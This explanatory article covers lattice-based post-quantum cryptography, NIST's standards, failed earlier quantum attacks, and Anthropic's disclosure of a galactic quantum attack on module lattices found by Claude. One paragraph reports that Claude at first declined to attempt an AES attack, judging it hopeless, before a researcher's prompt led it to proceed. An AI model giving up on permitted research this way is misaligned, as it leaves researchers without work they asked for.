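# How Claude found a theoretical quantum attack on lattice cryptography, and how Anthropic disclosed it

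## Lattice cryptography and what counts as an attack on it

On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, presenting results that unreleased versions of its model Claude had found. The main result is a quantum algorithm that in theory beats earlier attacks on some of the mathematical problems behind this kind of cryptography. It is far too slow to threaten any system in use.

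Lattice cryptography is a family of methods for encrypting data and signing messages. Its security depends on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space of many dimensions. It is the leading kind of post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and should resist attack by future quantum computers. Governments and companies are adopting it to replace older methods that a large quantum computer would break. Cryptanalysis is the study of how to break such systems, or how hard they are to break.

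### Why the older methods need replacing

When a browser connects to a website, the two sides have to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone may be listening to, and the site has to prove that it is the real one. Public-key cryptography does both. Each party has a public key it can share with anyone and a private key it keeps secret, and working out the private key from the public one requires solving a hard mathematical problem. In RSA, which dates from the 1970s, the problem is splitting a very large number into its prime factors. In elliptic-curve cryptography, which dates from 1985, it is working out how many times someone has added a point on a curve to itself.

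In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm that solves both problems. It turns each one into a search for a period, the interval after which a sequence repeats, and quantum computers are good at finding periods. To factor 15, for example, the algorithm can use the powers of 7. Their remainders after division by 15 run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 49, which leaves a remainder of 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For a number with hundreds of digits, the period is far too long for an ordinary computer to find.

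Existing quantum computers are too small to do this for real keys. According to Cloudflare's survey *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025*, the largest number one had factored without cheating was 15. But an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once a big enough machine exists, a strategy known as harvest-now-decrypt-later. Estimates of how big the machine must be have also fallen. In June 2025 the researcher Craig Gidney cut the estimate for breaking a standard RSA key from about 20 million qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) to under one million, purely by improving the software. According to quantum.security, a later paper from Oratomic outlined a way to run Shor's algorithm on 10,000 qubits. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gives US federal agencies until the end of 2030 to move their most sensitive systems to post-quantum encryption,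 and a further year for signatures.

A separate reason to hurry the move to post-quantum cryptography appeared within days of the lattice papers. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that now protects the internet. They withheld the details and did not name any particular system, but they said the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Tsai (2026) collected early reactions in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. In one of them, the engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred that the common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, but this is still a guess. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies had already backed a faster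 move to NIST's new algorithms in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

NIST had been looking for replacements since 2016, when it opened a public competition. Cryptographers from around the world submitted 82 schemes and spent years trying to break each other's. In 2022 NIST picked four to standardize, three of which use lattices. Lattices are attractive partly because they are fast. The lattice method for agreeing on keys usually takes less processor time than the elliptic-curve method it replaces, though it needs more data. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) puts the exchange at 2,272 bytes, compared with 64 for a modern elliptic curve. The alternatives to lattices are less efficient still. SLH-DSA, the only one of the four that doesn't use lattices, is the most conservative choice for signatures but also the worst performer.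 HQC, which NIST chose in 2025 as a backup for key agreement in case lattices turn out weaker than expected, needs about 7 kilobytes at its lowest security level, while the lattice scheme needs about 3 at its highest.

### Lattices and learning with errors

A lattice is the set of all points reachable from the origin by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of a few fixed vectors, called a basis. The same lattice has many bases, some much more informative than others. For example, the vectors (11, 7) and (16, 9) form a basis for a two-dimensional lattice, but both are long, and it is hard to tell from them how closely the points are packed. Three times (11, 7) minus twice (16, 9) is (1, 3), and this point and its mirror image (−1, −3) are the closest nonzero points to the origin. The shortest vector problem is to find such a point from an unhelpful basis. This is easy in two dimensions,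 but in many hundreds of dimensions, the best known general methods take time that grows exponentially with the dimension, even on a quantum computer.

Most lattice encryption uses a related problem, learning with errors (LWE), in which an attacker must recover a secret from linear equations with small errors added. In a toy version, the secret is the pair (3, 5) and all arithmetic is modulo 17, meaning that every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 17. To make a sample, the owner of the secret picks a random public pair, say (4, 7), and computes 4·3 + 7·5 = 47, which is 13 modulo 17. The owner then adds an error of +1 and publishes 14. For the public pair (2, 9), the sum is 2·3 + 9·5 = 51, which is 0 modulo 17, and adding an error of −1 gives 16.

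If the owner had published the exact values 13 and 0, anyone could find the secret with school algebra. With x and y as the unknowns, the equations are 4x + 7y = 13 and 2x + 9y = 0. Doubling the second equation gives 4x + 18y = 0, which becomes 4x + y = 0 because 18 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 17. Subtracting that from the first equation gives 6y = 13, so y = 5 (because 30 leaves 13), and then x = 3. This method is called Gaussian elimination, and a computer can do it quickly for thousands of unknowns.

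The same steps applied to the published values, 14 and 16, give x = 13 and y = 14, which is far from the secret. Elimination multiplies and combines the equations, which makes the errors grow until they obscure the answer. In the toy example, changing the 14 to 13 changes the computed x by 12 and y by 3.

An attacker who knows that every error is −1, 0 or +1 could still try all nine combinations and test the resulting secrets against further samples. This is quick with two unknowns, but the most widely used version of NIST's key-agreement standard has 768, which would mean trying 3^768 combinations, a number with 367 digits. There are more efficient methods than guessing, and they use lattices.

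Suppose the owner publishes one more sample, for the pair (2, 1), with an exact value of 11 and an error of 0. Every possible secret yields a triple of exact values, and these triples, together with all those obtained by adding multiples of 17 to their entries, form a lattice in three dimensions. The true secret corresponds to the lattice point (13, 17, 11), since 0 and 17 are the same modulo 17. The published triple (14, 16, 11) lies just off the lattice, closer to that point than to any other. Solving LWE therefore means finding the lattice point closest to a given position, and a fast way of finding short vectors would solve it too.

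The public key consists of a matrix A and a vector t = As + e modulo q, where s is the secret and e is the vector of errors. Cryptographers often use a version of the problem in which the attacker only has to distinguish t from a random vector. If even that is infeasible, the public key reveals nothing useful about the secret. To send a single bit, the sender builds a new noisy sum from the public key and adds either 0 or about half of q. The receiver uses s to calculate and subtract the predictable part, then checks whether the result is closer to 0 or to half of q. The errors must be small enough for this rounding to work and large enough to defeat the attacker.

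### Structured lattices, degree and rank

Plain LWE is bulky. With 768 unknowns and as many equations, the matrix A has 589,824 separate random entries, and the simple scheme just described encrypts one bit at a time. Designers reduce this bulk by giving the matrix a pattern.

The pattern comes from treating blocks of numbers as polynomials. The pair (4, 7) represents 4 + 7X, with the rule that X² = −1. Multiplying by X gives −7 + 4X, or the pair (10, 4) modulo 17. This moves each number one place to the right, except the last, which returns to the front with its sign changed. A single row therefore determines the whole square of numbers. Real schemes use much longer blocks, with the rule X^n = −1 for some n that is a power of two. Mathematicians call the resulting number system a power-of-two cyclotomic ring.

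The length of a block, n, is called the degree, and the number of blocks in the secret, k, is called the rank. ML-KEM-768, the version of NIST's key-agreement standard with 768 unknowns, has degree 256 and rank 3. Its matrix is a 3-by-3 arrangement of polynomials, which takes 2,304 numbers to write down, 256 times fewer than the plain matrix would. One ciphertext carries 256 bits, and a shortcut called the number-theoretic transform makes multiplying the polynomials very fast. Lattices built this way are called module lattices, and the corresponding problem is Module-LWE, or Ring-LWE when the rank is 1.

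This efficiency comes from symmetry, and an attacker may be able to use it too. In a module lattice, shifting each block of a lattice vector along by one place and flipping the sign as above always produces another vector of the same lattice, a regularity that unstructured lattices lack. Designers accepted the risk because years of work had produced no way to exploit the symmetry against schemes like these. Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) that the most practical attacks essentially ignore the structure and treat the lattice as a generic one. In 2025 Patton and Schwabe could still write that the polynomial in ML-KEM had no algebraic structure known to permit attacks.

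### The NIST standards and their use

Three of NIST's selections rest on structured lattices. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on Module-LWE, and NIST published both as final standards in August 2024. ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a secret key. One side generates a random key and wraps it with the other's public key, and only the holder of the private key can unwrap it. ML-DSA makes digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or issued a certificate.

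FN-DSA is also a signature scheme, but it rests on a different lattice problem, NTRU. Its keys and signatures are smaller than those of ML-DSA, but it is hard to implement safely because signing uses floating-point arithmetic, and NIST prioritized the other schemes. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* of 30 November 2026, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, still listed only ML-KEM and ML-DSA as NIST's current structured-lattice standards.

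NIST defines the strength of these schemes by comparison with the cipher AES. Breaking ML-KEM-512 should be at least as hard as finding an AES-128 key by trying every possible key. ML-KEM-768 and ML-KEM-1024 are compared with AES-192 and AES-256, respectively.

ML-KEM is already widely used. Most browsers and web servers support it in TLS, the protocol that secures web pages. The messaging services Signal and iMessage also use it, as does OpenSSH, a common tool for logging in to remote computers. By June 2026, post-quantum encryption protected over two-thirds of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare's network, according to Cloudflare's *The post-quantum EO is an important milestone* (2026). On the web, ML-KEM-768 usually runs together with an older elliptic-curve method, so an attacker has to defeat both. Post-quantum signatures are much further behind. Cloudflare itself was still only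 piloting them, partly because a certificate is useless until browsers, servers and certificate authorities all accept it. This delay is less dangerous because an attacker who gets a quantum computer later can't use it to impersonate a website in connections that have already ended.

### Three meanings of "attack"

Cryptographers use the word "attack" for results that differ greatly in severity. In everyday speech, it suggests a practical break, where someone with obtainable equipment can read messages or forge signatures. No one has published a practical break of ML-KEM or ML-DSA.

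A method can also count as an attack if it lowers the estimated amount of computation needed to break a system at real key sizes, even if the attack remains infeasible. Lattice cryptographers maintain a shared program, the lattice-estimator, that estimates how much computation the best known methods would need for a given set of parameters. When Patton and Schwabe ran a rough estimate for ML-KEM-768, the faster of the two methods it listed needed about 2^174 operations. They also tried a simplified teaching scheme with 600 unknowns. Two general methods would have needed about 2^180 and 2^226 operations, but an algebraic method that does not apply to ML-KEM needed about 2^129, roughly 2^51 times fewer than the faster general method. No computer could carry out even that attack, but a designer would have to choose larger parameters because the scheme no longer has its intended security margin.

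In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a candidate signature scheme, though no production system was affected. According to The Hacker News (2026), HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 are the versions meant to meet NIST's security levels, while HAWK-256 exists as a target for cryptanalysts. Breaking HAWK-256 would therefore not be a practical break of the scheme.

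The remaining kind of result is an asymptotic improvement. It concerns how the cost of an attack grows as the problem grows without limit, and it may have no bearing on the cost at any particular size. An invented example shows how far apart these can be. Suppose one attack takes 2^(n/4) steps and another takes 2^((log₂ n)³) steps:

| Degree n | Steps at 2^(n/4) | Steps at 2^((log₂ n)³) |
|---|---|---|
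| 256 | 2^64 | 2^512 |
| 4,096 | 2^1024 | 2^1728 |
| 16,384 | 2^4096 | 2^2744 |
| 65,536 | 2^16384 | 2^4096 |

The method in the right-hand column is far better asymptotically but much worse at a degree of 256. It outperforms the other method only at degrees so large that both would require more computation than any computer could ever perform. Computer scientists call a method galactic if it outperforms others only on inputs too large to occur in practice.

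Anthropic's main result is a theoretical quantum attack whose running time is quasi-polynomial for a fixed rank, which is much faster than exponential for large degrees. But CIRG judged that attacking ML-KEM or ML-DSA this way would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. The speedup appears as the degree n grows, whereas ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by raising the rank. NIST (2026) assessed the results and said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

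Cryptographers still take asymptotic results seriously, largely because nobody has proved that LWE is hard. Theorems tie its difficulty to that of other lattice problems, but cryptographers believe those are hard because capable people have failed for decades to solve them quickly. A much better asymptotic attack on structured lattices removes part of that evidence. It means that the symmetry helps an attacker in at least some range, so the habit of estimating security as if the structure were absent needs a new justification at the sizes people use.

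Attacks also tend to improve once others work on them, as happened with the resource estimates for Shor's algorithm. CIRG thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the new algorithm soon, but left open whether they would reduce the computation needed to break the NIST standards. Most of the gap between a galactic algorithm and a practical one may prove impossible to close, but that is hard to know in advance.

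Replacing cryptography is slow. NIST's competition took eight years to produce its first standards, and traffic recorded in the meantime stays exposed to later attacks. Few substitutes are ready if structured lattices fail. In October 2025, ML-KEM was the only post-quantum key agreement method that NIST had standardized. Cloudflare noted that the intended backup, HQC, rests on different mathematics but has a similar algebraic structure, so a breakthrough against one could conceivably carry over to the other.

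## What people and AI systems had tried before November 2026

Researchers had looked for fast quantum attacks on lattices for over twenty years before Anthropic's papers. They had some success against highly structured lattices but none against lattices in general. Two widely noticed claims of success against general lattices were each found to be wrong within two weeks. AI systems contributed little until 2026, when general-purpose models began to produce new results in cryptanalysis and the theory behind it.

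### Ideal lattices

Short vectors are harder to find the shorter they have to be, but an attacker rarely needs the shortest one. The LLL algorithm of 1982 runs quickly on any lattice, but the vector it returns may be longer than the shortest by a factor that grows exponentially with the dimension. To threaten lattice cryptography, an algorithm would have to quickly find a vector within a polynomial factor of the shortest, such as n or n², where n is the dimension. Chen (2024), in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, observed that period finding and the other quantum techniques with large speedups did not seem to help with this for general lattices.

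Between 2014 and 2016, several groups found efficient quantum algorithms for problems about ideal lattices, which are module lattices of rank 1. Ronald Cramer, Léo Ducas, Chris Peikert and Oded Regev studied the case in which a single, unusually short vector generates the lattice. Together with a quantum algorithm by Jean-François Biasse and Fang Song, their method recovers that vector in polynomial time. This was enough to break a few experimental schemes that used such a vector as the private key.

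In 2017 Cramer, Ducas and Benjamin Wesolowski gave an algorithm for ideal lattices more generally, under some number-theoretic assumptions. But the vectors it finds can be longer than the shortest by a factor of roughly 2^√n, where n is the degree. That is much smaller than an exponential factor but still much larger than a polynomial one. At degree 256 it is about 65,000, ignoring lower-order terms.

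None of these algorithms broke Ring-LWE, even though its secret is a single block. An attacker has to search a lattice that accounts for the errors as well as the secret, so its rank is at least 2, and the methods for ideal lattices do not work at that rank. For years the step from rank 1 to rank 2 seemed to protect structured schemes from quantum computers, and Anthropic's algorithm matters mainly because it works beyond rank 1.

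On ordinary computers, structure had begun to give attackers a small advantage at realistic sizes. The thesis *On Structured Lattices in Cryptology* (Bambury, 2025) argued that designers need to understand attacks on the structure to choose safe parameters. A few months later, *On the Concrete Hardness Gap Between MLWE and LWE* (Ogilvie, 2026) tested the usual practice of estimating the security of Module-LWE as if it were plain LWE. It showed that in common versions of the problem, an attacker can use symmetries to do strictly better than the best corresponding attack on plain LWE. This exposed a flaw in the estimates but did not break any standard.

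### Chen's claim of April 2024

In the paper of 10 April 2024, Yilei Chen, a cryptographer at Tsinghua University, claimed to have solved a much harder problem, LWE itself, with a polynomial-time quantum algorithm. The algorithm didn't require any structure, but the errors had to be small enough compared with the modulus q. Combined with earlier theorems by Regev, it would also have given fast quantum algorithms for approximate short-vector problems on every lattice, within a factor of about n^4.5. Until then, nobody had found even a subexponential quantum algorithm that solved these problems within any polynomial factor.

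Chen pointed out that the algorithm would not break the schemes NIST had chosen. For errors as small as those schemes use, it needed a modulus of at least about n², where n is the number of unknowns. With 768 unknowns, that is roughly 590,000, while ML-KEM uses 3,329. Even so, the result would have removed much of the reason for believing that lattices resist quantum computers, and other researchers might have improved the algorithm enough to break those schemes.

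On 18 April, Hongxun Wu and the complexity theorist Thomas Vidick independently found an error in the last of the algorithm's nine steps, which was supposed to extract a linear equation about the secret. Chen did not know how to repair the step and withdrew the claim eight days after making it.

In May 2026 a researcher named Luo announced a quantum attack on ML-KEM and three other lattice schemes. According to *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU*, the cryptographers Daniel Apon and Thomas Espitau had both confirmed fatal flaws by 25 May. Apon noticed that the quantity the attack would compute from an ML-KEM key doesn't depend on the secret, so it can't reveal anything about it.

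### Simon's claim of August 2026

One claim was harder to dismiss because it came from Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services, whose quantum algorithm from the early 1990s led directly to Shor's. On 3 August 2026, Simon submitted a preliminary draft to the Cryptology ePrint Archive, where cryptographers post papers before peer review. The draft, *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026), claimed to solve a problem that researchers had connected to lattices two decades earlier.

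In the dihedral coset problem, the solver receives many quantum states, each combining two numbers separated by the same secret distance, and must find that distance. In 2004 Regev showed that a fast quantum algorithm for this problem would also find short vectors in certain lattices. In 2018 Zvika Brakerski, Elena Kirshanova, Damien Stehlé and Weiqiang Wen extended the connection to LWE. The best general algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which Greg Kuperberg published in 2005, takes roughly 2^√n steps, but it needs many more reliable states than lattice problems can provide. In 2025 Kirshanova and four colleagues solved a variant in quasi-polynomial time, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (Ivezic, 2026). Their algorithm does not cover the versions that come from LWE.

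Simon's algorithm would have run in polynomial time, solving LWE and finding lattice vectors within a factor of about √n of the shortest, ignoring logarithmic terms. It did not rely on lattice structure, so it would also have threatened schemes such as FrodoKEM, whose designers avoided structured lattices as a precaution.

The number of samples needed would still have been very large. *Beyond LWE* (2026), a survey of what cryptographers could use if this problem turned out to be easy, puts it at no less than n^13 for each bit of output. But researchers often find ways to lower such exponents. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein recalled that the first deterministic polynomial-time test for prime numbers had an exponent of 12, which later work reduced to 6.

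Several of Simon's proofs were only sketches, and other researchers began checking them almost immediately. Bernstein, Kirshanova, Apon and the quantum algorithms researcher Sam Jaques worked through the paper on a Discord server, where Simon joined them. By 9 August they had found serious problems with two central lemmas. Kirshanova reported that an AI-assisted analysis had found a possible bug in one of them. Apon tried to repair the other, got stuck, and announced the next day that he believed it was false. When Simon posted a revised proof on 11 August, Apon replied the same night with a one-page counterexample. *Rigorous Statements and Proofs of the Lemmas in Simon's Algorithm* (2026), a separate effort, restates the lemmas precisely enough to check.

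The gap in the proof left open whether another analysis could show that the algorithm works. On 15 August, twelve days after the archive received Simon's draft, Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry proved in *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP* (Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry, 2026) that the algorithm cannot work. Simon had cited a personal communication from Ragavan in support of the draft's conclusions about lattices.

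The refutation is that the algorithm throws away too much information. Each sample comes with a random number called its label, and the algorithm effectively uses only the first third of the label's digits. Gupte and colleagues showed that an algorithm with only this much information can guess the last bit of the secret hardly better than chance, with an advantage that shrinks roughly like 2^(−n/3). A later analysis, *A Fourier-Label Information-Loss Barrier for Dihedral Coset Algorithms* (2026), also rules out some superficial fixes, such as postponing a measurement, and concludes that the algorithm is either incorrect or not even subexponential.

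Gupte and colleagues released Lean code so that others could check the argument by computer. Simon responded in a note on 7 October and revised the paper the next day, but according to Ivezic, the refutation still stood on 11 October. The refutation also shows what any future algorithm built on Regev's approach will probably have to do differently.

Chen's and Simon's claims both failed quickly because a few specialists dropped other work to read them. The failures are only weak evidence that lattice problems are hard, because each rules out only a narrow class of methods.

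### Machine learning before 2026

Early machine-learning attacks used neural networks trained for a single task. In 2019 Aron Gohr trained networks to distinguish the output of a weakened version of the cipher Speck from random data. Like many ciphers, Speck scrambles its input by repeating the same operation, and each repetition is called a round. Gohr's networks helped recover keys from an 11-round version in about 2^38 operations, compared with about 2^46 for earlier attacks, but the full 22-round cipher remained secure.

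The SALSA project, which Emily Wenger, Mingjie Chen, François Charton and Kristin Lauter began in 2022, applied similar methods to LWE. Its first version used transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, and recovered secrets with up to 128 entries. These secrets were almost all zeros, with a few ones, which made them much easier to find than the secrets in real encryption.

Later versions reached the dimensions of real schemes, but still only for sparse secrets. *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (2024) compared several attacks using the parameters of Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM. At Kyber's smallest size, with 512 unknowns, SALSA and a related statistical method recovered secrets with 9 to 11 nonzero entries in 28 to 36 hours. A standard lattice attack had not recovered them after more than 1,100 hours. In a real ML-KEM-512 key, about 350 of the 512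 entries are nonzero, so these attacks posed no threat to it.

*NoMod* (Bassotto, Franch and colleagues, 2025) continued this research by combining statistical estimation with conventional lattice methods to attack Module-LWE. In all these projects, people chose the approach and the network handled one part of it.

### General models as cryptanalysts

The general models of 2026 could take on much more of the research. They could read the literature, propose an attack, write code to test it and start again if it failed. Anthropic wrote in July that only a year earlier, language models had been unable to break even the most basic ciphers. By then its model Claude Mythos Preview had improved the best known attacks on several well-studied designs:

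| Target | Version attacked | Earlier best attack | Claude's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK (signatures) | HAWK-256, the smallest | about 2^64 operations | about 2^38 operations |
| AES-128 (encryption) | 7 of 10 rounds | needs 2^105 chosen messages | 200 to 800 times faster, still impractical |
| LEA (encryption) | 13 of 24 rounds | 2^98 message pairs and 2^86 work | under 2^30 messages, under an hour on a desktop |
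| Serpent-128 (encryption) | 6 of 32 rounds | over 2^70 message pairs and 2^90 decryptions | practical key recovery |

The HAWK result most resembles the later lattice papers, because it also depends on a symmetry. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would permit an attack, but they did not know whether anyone could find such a symmetry. Claude found one in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The person supervising it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on project management. HAWK had by then survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Its designers would now have to double the key size to restore its security, which would remove much of its appeal.

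At first, it was hard to get Claude to try attacking AES. It replied that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied cipher in existence. A researcher told it that models tend to give up on problems they think are impossible, and Claude then rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas. It found the main idea for the attack after three days of largely independent work and refined the attack over the next few days. It produced about a billion tokens (word fragments) in the process.

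Checking took much longer. A researcher can test attacks like those on HAWK and LEA by picking a random key and seeing whether the program recovers it. Nobody can run the AES attack, so two Anthropic researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, spent nearly a month studying the argument before they were confident it was correct. The company warned that people might soon be unable to keep up with models' results.

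Other researchers found that AI could also uncover simpler mistakes in published cryptography. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (2026), Olejnik and Naskrecki had AI agents generate large numbers of possible attacks and discard any that failed exact tests before a person looked at the rest. They found failures in eight published constructions. One was a lattice-based voting protocol that should have let voters conceal their choice from someone coercing them, but did not. Another was a lattice-based commitment, which is meant to work like a sealed envelope but could be opened to show any message. All the failures came from how the designers had built on the underlying hard problem, not from the problem itself, so they provide little evidence about whether LWE is secure.

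In October, Claude also answered an old question about the standard elliptic curves. The curves derive from unexplained numbers, called seeds, that the US National Security Agency supplied, and some cryptographers had long wondered whether the agency had chosen them to hide a weakness. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the seeds were just timestamps, a finding about the curves' history and not an attack on them.

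The public results cover only part of the work from this period. The undisclosed weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December came from tests of unreleased models in the preceding months.

### The formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem

If people can't check AI results quickly enough, computers may be able to do part of the checking. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. Rewriting a proof in such a language is called formalization, and it is laborious because Lean requires every step, including those that mathematicians leave out because they consider them obvious.

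Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but two months into the review, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap that took him a year to close. The published proof runs to 129 pages. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a project to formalize a proof of the theorem, which he expected to take years.

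Claude formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, from 7 to 17 August 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of copies of an internal research model worked in parallel and wrote about 13 million lines of Lean, over five times as much as the main community library of formal mathematics. The final version has 29,511 theorems, according to Anthropic's more detailed write-up. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who ran the project, gave only occasional instructions about what to prioritize.

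Several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of what they had already done. The agents succeeded after Peng moved them to a platform that kept a map of all the theorems and how they depended on one another. Each agent could then see what still needed proving and reuse what the others had finished.

Claude followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument that three mathematicians had written out, and did not discover a new proof. Buzzard told The Next Web that the result teaches us nothing about mathematics (*The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*). He was much more impressed by what it showed about formalization, which he thought could reduce referees' work and expose errors in the existing literature.

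The main benefit for cryptanalysis is that a model can now deliver a long proof together with a version a computer can check. Anthropic reported that Claude was already writing many of its new proofs in Lean as it worked, and seemed to use the partial results to test its ideas. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from the axioms, but people still have to check that the theorem means what they think it does.

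### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI models disproved a central assumption of theoretical computer science about a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n switches and a list of rules, each naming three switches and a position for each one. A rule is satisfied if at least one of its switches is in the named position, and the goal is to decide whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, and each additional switch doubles the number.

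Computer scientists knew faster methods than trying every setting, but all of them still took exponential time. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this is unavoidable. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that, for some constant c greater than 0, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT puzzle with n variables in fewer than 2^(cn) steps. Many results about the difficulty of other problems depend on it.

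On 26 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis. The model's algorithm takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps for any positive c, however small, once n is large enough. A day later, Anthropic posted *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026), a refutation by an internal Claude model. Both algorithms can also count the solutions, which is harder than deciding whether one exists, and both companies formalized their results in Lean. As Popular AI noted in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026), the refutation does not show that P equals NP, which would mean that puzzles like 3-SAT can be solved in polynomial time.

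It also has no practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the faster of the two versions of OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. Szeider also found that the Lean version correctly states the intended result, though with a slightly weaker bound on the running time.

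The computer check came before outside experts had a proof they could comfortably read. The journalist Xu Yue (许悦, 2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, reported that OpenAI had asked Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to lead the effort to understand and verify the result. Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. OpenAI did not pay them or require them to sign confidentiality agreements. Impagliazzo described the first version they received as completely unreadable, and the team produced a clearer one before publication. They planned to write a fully readable proof and to hold one review meeting online by the end of the year and another in person in 2027.

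### Classical attacks on structured lattices

The refutation soon led to attacks on structured lattices. In its assessment of Anthropic's findings, CIRG mentioned recent attacks that use OpenAI's result and run on ordinary computers in slightly subexponential time. It noted that Anthropic's quantum algorithm is separate from them.

*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) describes an attack of this kind. ChatGPT wrote the document, dated 21 November, with what the document describes as a lot of prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart. The main version of the attack applies to Ring-LWE when every entry of the secret is 0 or 1, the errors are spread evenly over a known range and the modulus is a power of two. ML-KEM meets none of these conditions, though later sections extend the attack to other kinds of secret and modulus under additional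 assumptions.

The improvement is very small. With the other parameters fixed, the exponent in the running time grows like n divided by the square root of log n, instead of like n. Even when n is 65,536, that square root is only 4 (using logarithms to base 2). The attack also has the same enormous starting size as the ETH algorithm, so it would not beat conventional methods at any realistic size. Smart presents it as a derivation for other mathematicians to review, not as a practical attack.

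A separate paper, *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (October 2026), reached a similar kind of result without using the refutation of ETH. Researchers knew that LWE becomes somewhat easier when the errors are small, and Sanjeev Arora and Rong Ge had given a provable subexponential algorithm for such cases in 2011. The 2026 paper extends this work to structured lattices, including problems of the type behind ML-KEM. Its algorithms need time and memory of about 2^(C·n/ln ln n), where C is an unspecified constant. For 768 unknowns, ln ln n is only about 1.9, so even a modest C would cancel the gain.

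## What the four papers state

One of Anthropic's four papers presents a quantum attack on structured lattices, and the other three strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. The attack is the most prominent result, but the contrast between the two kinds of lattice matters almost as much to anyone choosing cryptography that has to last for decades.

### The quantum attack

The attack paper is titled *Galactic quasi-polynomial quantum algorithms for integral and module lattices*. "Galactic" means that the attack has an advantage only at impractically large sizes. An integral lattice is one in which the dot product of any two vectors is a whole number. For example, the two-dimensional lattice generated by (11, 7) and (16, 9) is integral, and the dot product of those two vectors is 11·16 + 7·9 = 239. Any lattice whose points all have whole-number coordinates is integral, with or without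 extra symmetry. Even so, according to CIRG, Anthropic found no better quantum attack on the mainstream encryption systems that use unstructured lattices.

The part about module lattices is the one that concerns cryptographers. CIRG describes the algorithm as an attack on certain module-lattice problems, including some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. The versions differ in their ring, rank, modulus and error size, and an algorithm that solves one may fail on another. Chen's withdrawn 2024 algorithm, for example, would have needed a much larger modulus than ML-KEM uses.

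The rings are the power-of-two cyclotomic rings, which ML-KEM, ML-DSA and FN-DSA all use, with low ranks. Ryan therefore thinks the results could affect the security analysis of all three, though the modulus, the errors and the rank each strongly influence whether an attack succeeds. The paper states that its attacks are impractical for the parameters of ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

CIRG gives the running time for rank k and degree n as

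n^(poly(k) · log n),

ignoring factors that are polynomial in the length of the input. Here poly(k) stands for some polynomial in the rank, such as k² or 5k³. If the rank stays fixed, poly(k) is just a constant, and the running time becomes n^(O(log n)), where the O stands for a constant multiple.

Since n equals 2^(log₂ n), a running time of n^(c·log₂ n) can be written as 2^(c·(log₂ n)²). The exponent contains the square of log₂ n, whereas the exponent for an exponential attack contains n.

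Doubling the degree n multiplies a polynomial running time of n³ by 8, whatever the starting size. For a running time of n^(log₂ n), the factor grows slowly with n. It is 2^17 when the degree rises from 256 to 512, which takes the running time from 2^64 to 2^81, and 2^33 when the degree rises from 65,536 to 131,072. An exponential running time of 2^(n/4) would go up by a factor of 2^16384 in that second case.

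This is a far larger improvement than those from earlier in the autumn, which came from attacks that run on ordinary computers. Those attacks reduced the exponent by a factor such as the square root of log n, so the running time stayed close to exponential.

### Why the attack does not reach the standards

The speedup appears only as the degree grows, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the degree n at 256 and gain security by increasing the rank. The rank is 2 in ML-KEM-512, 3 in ML-KEM-768 and 4 in ML-KEM-1024.

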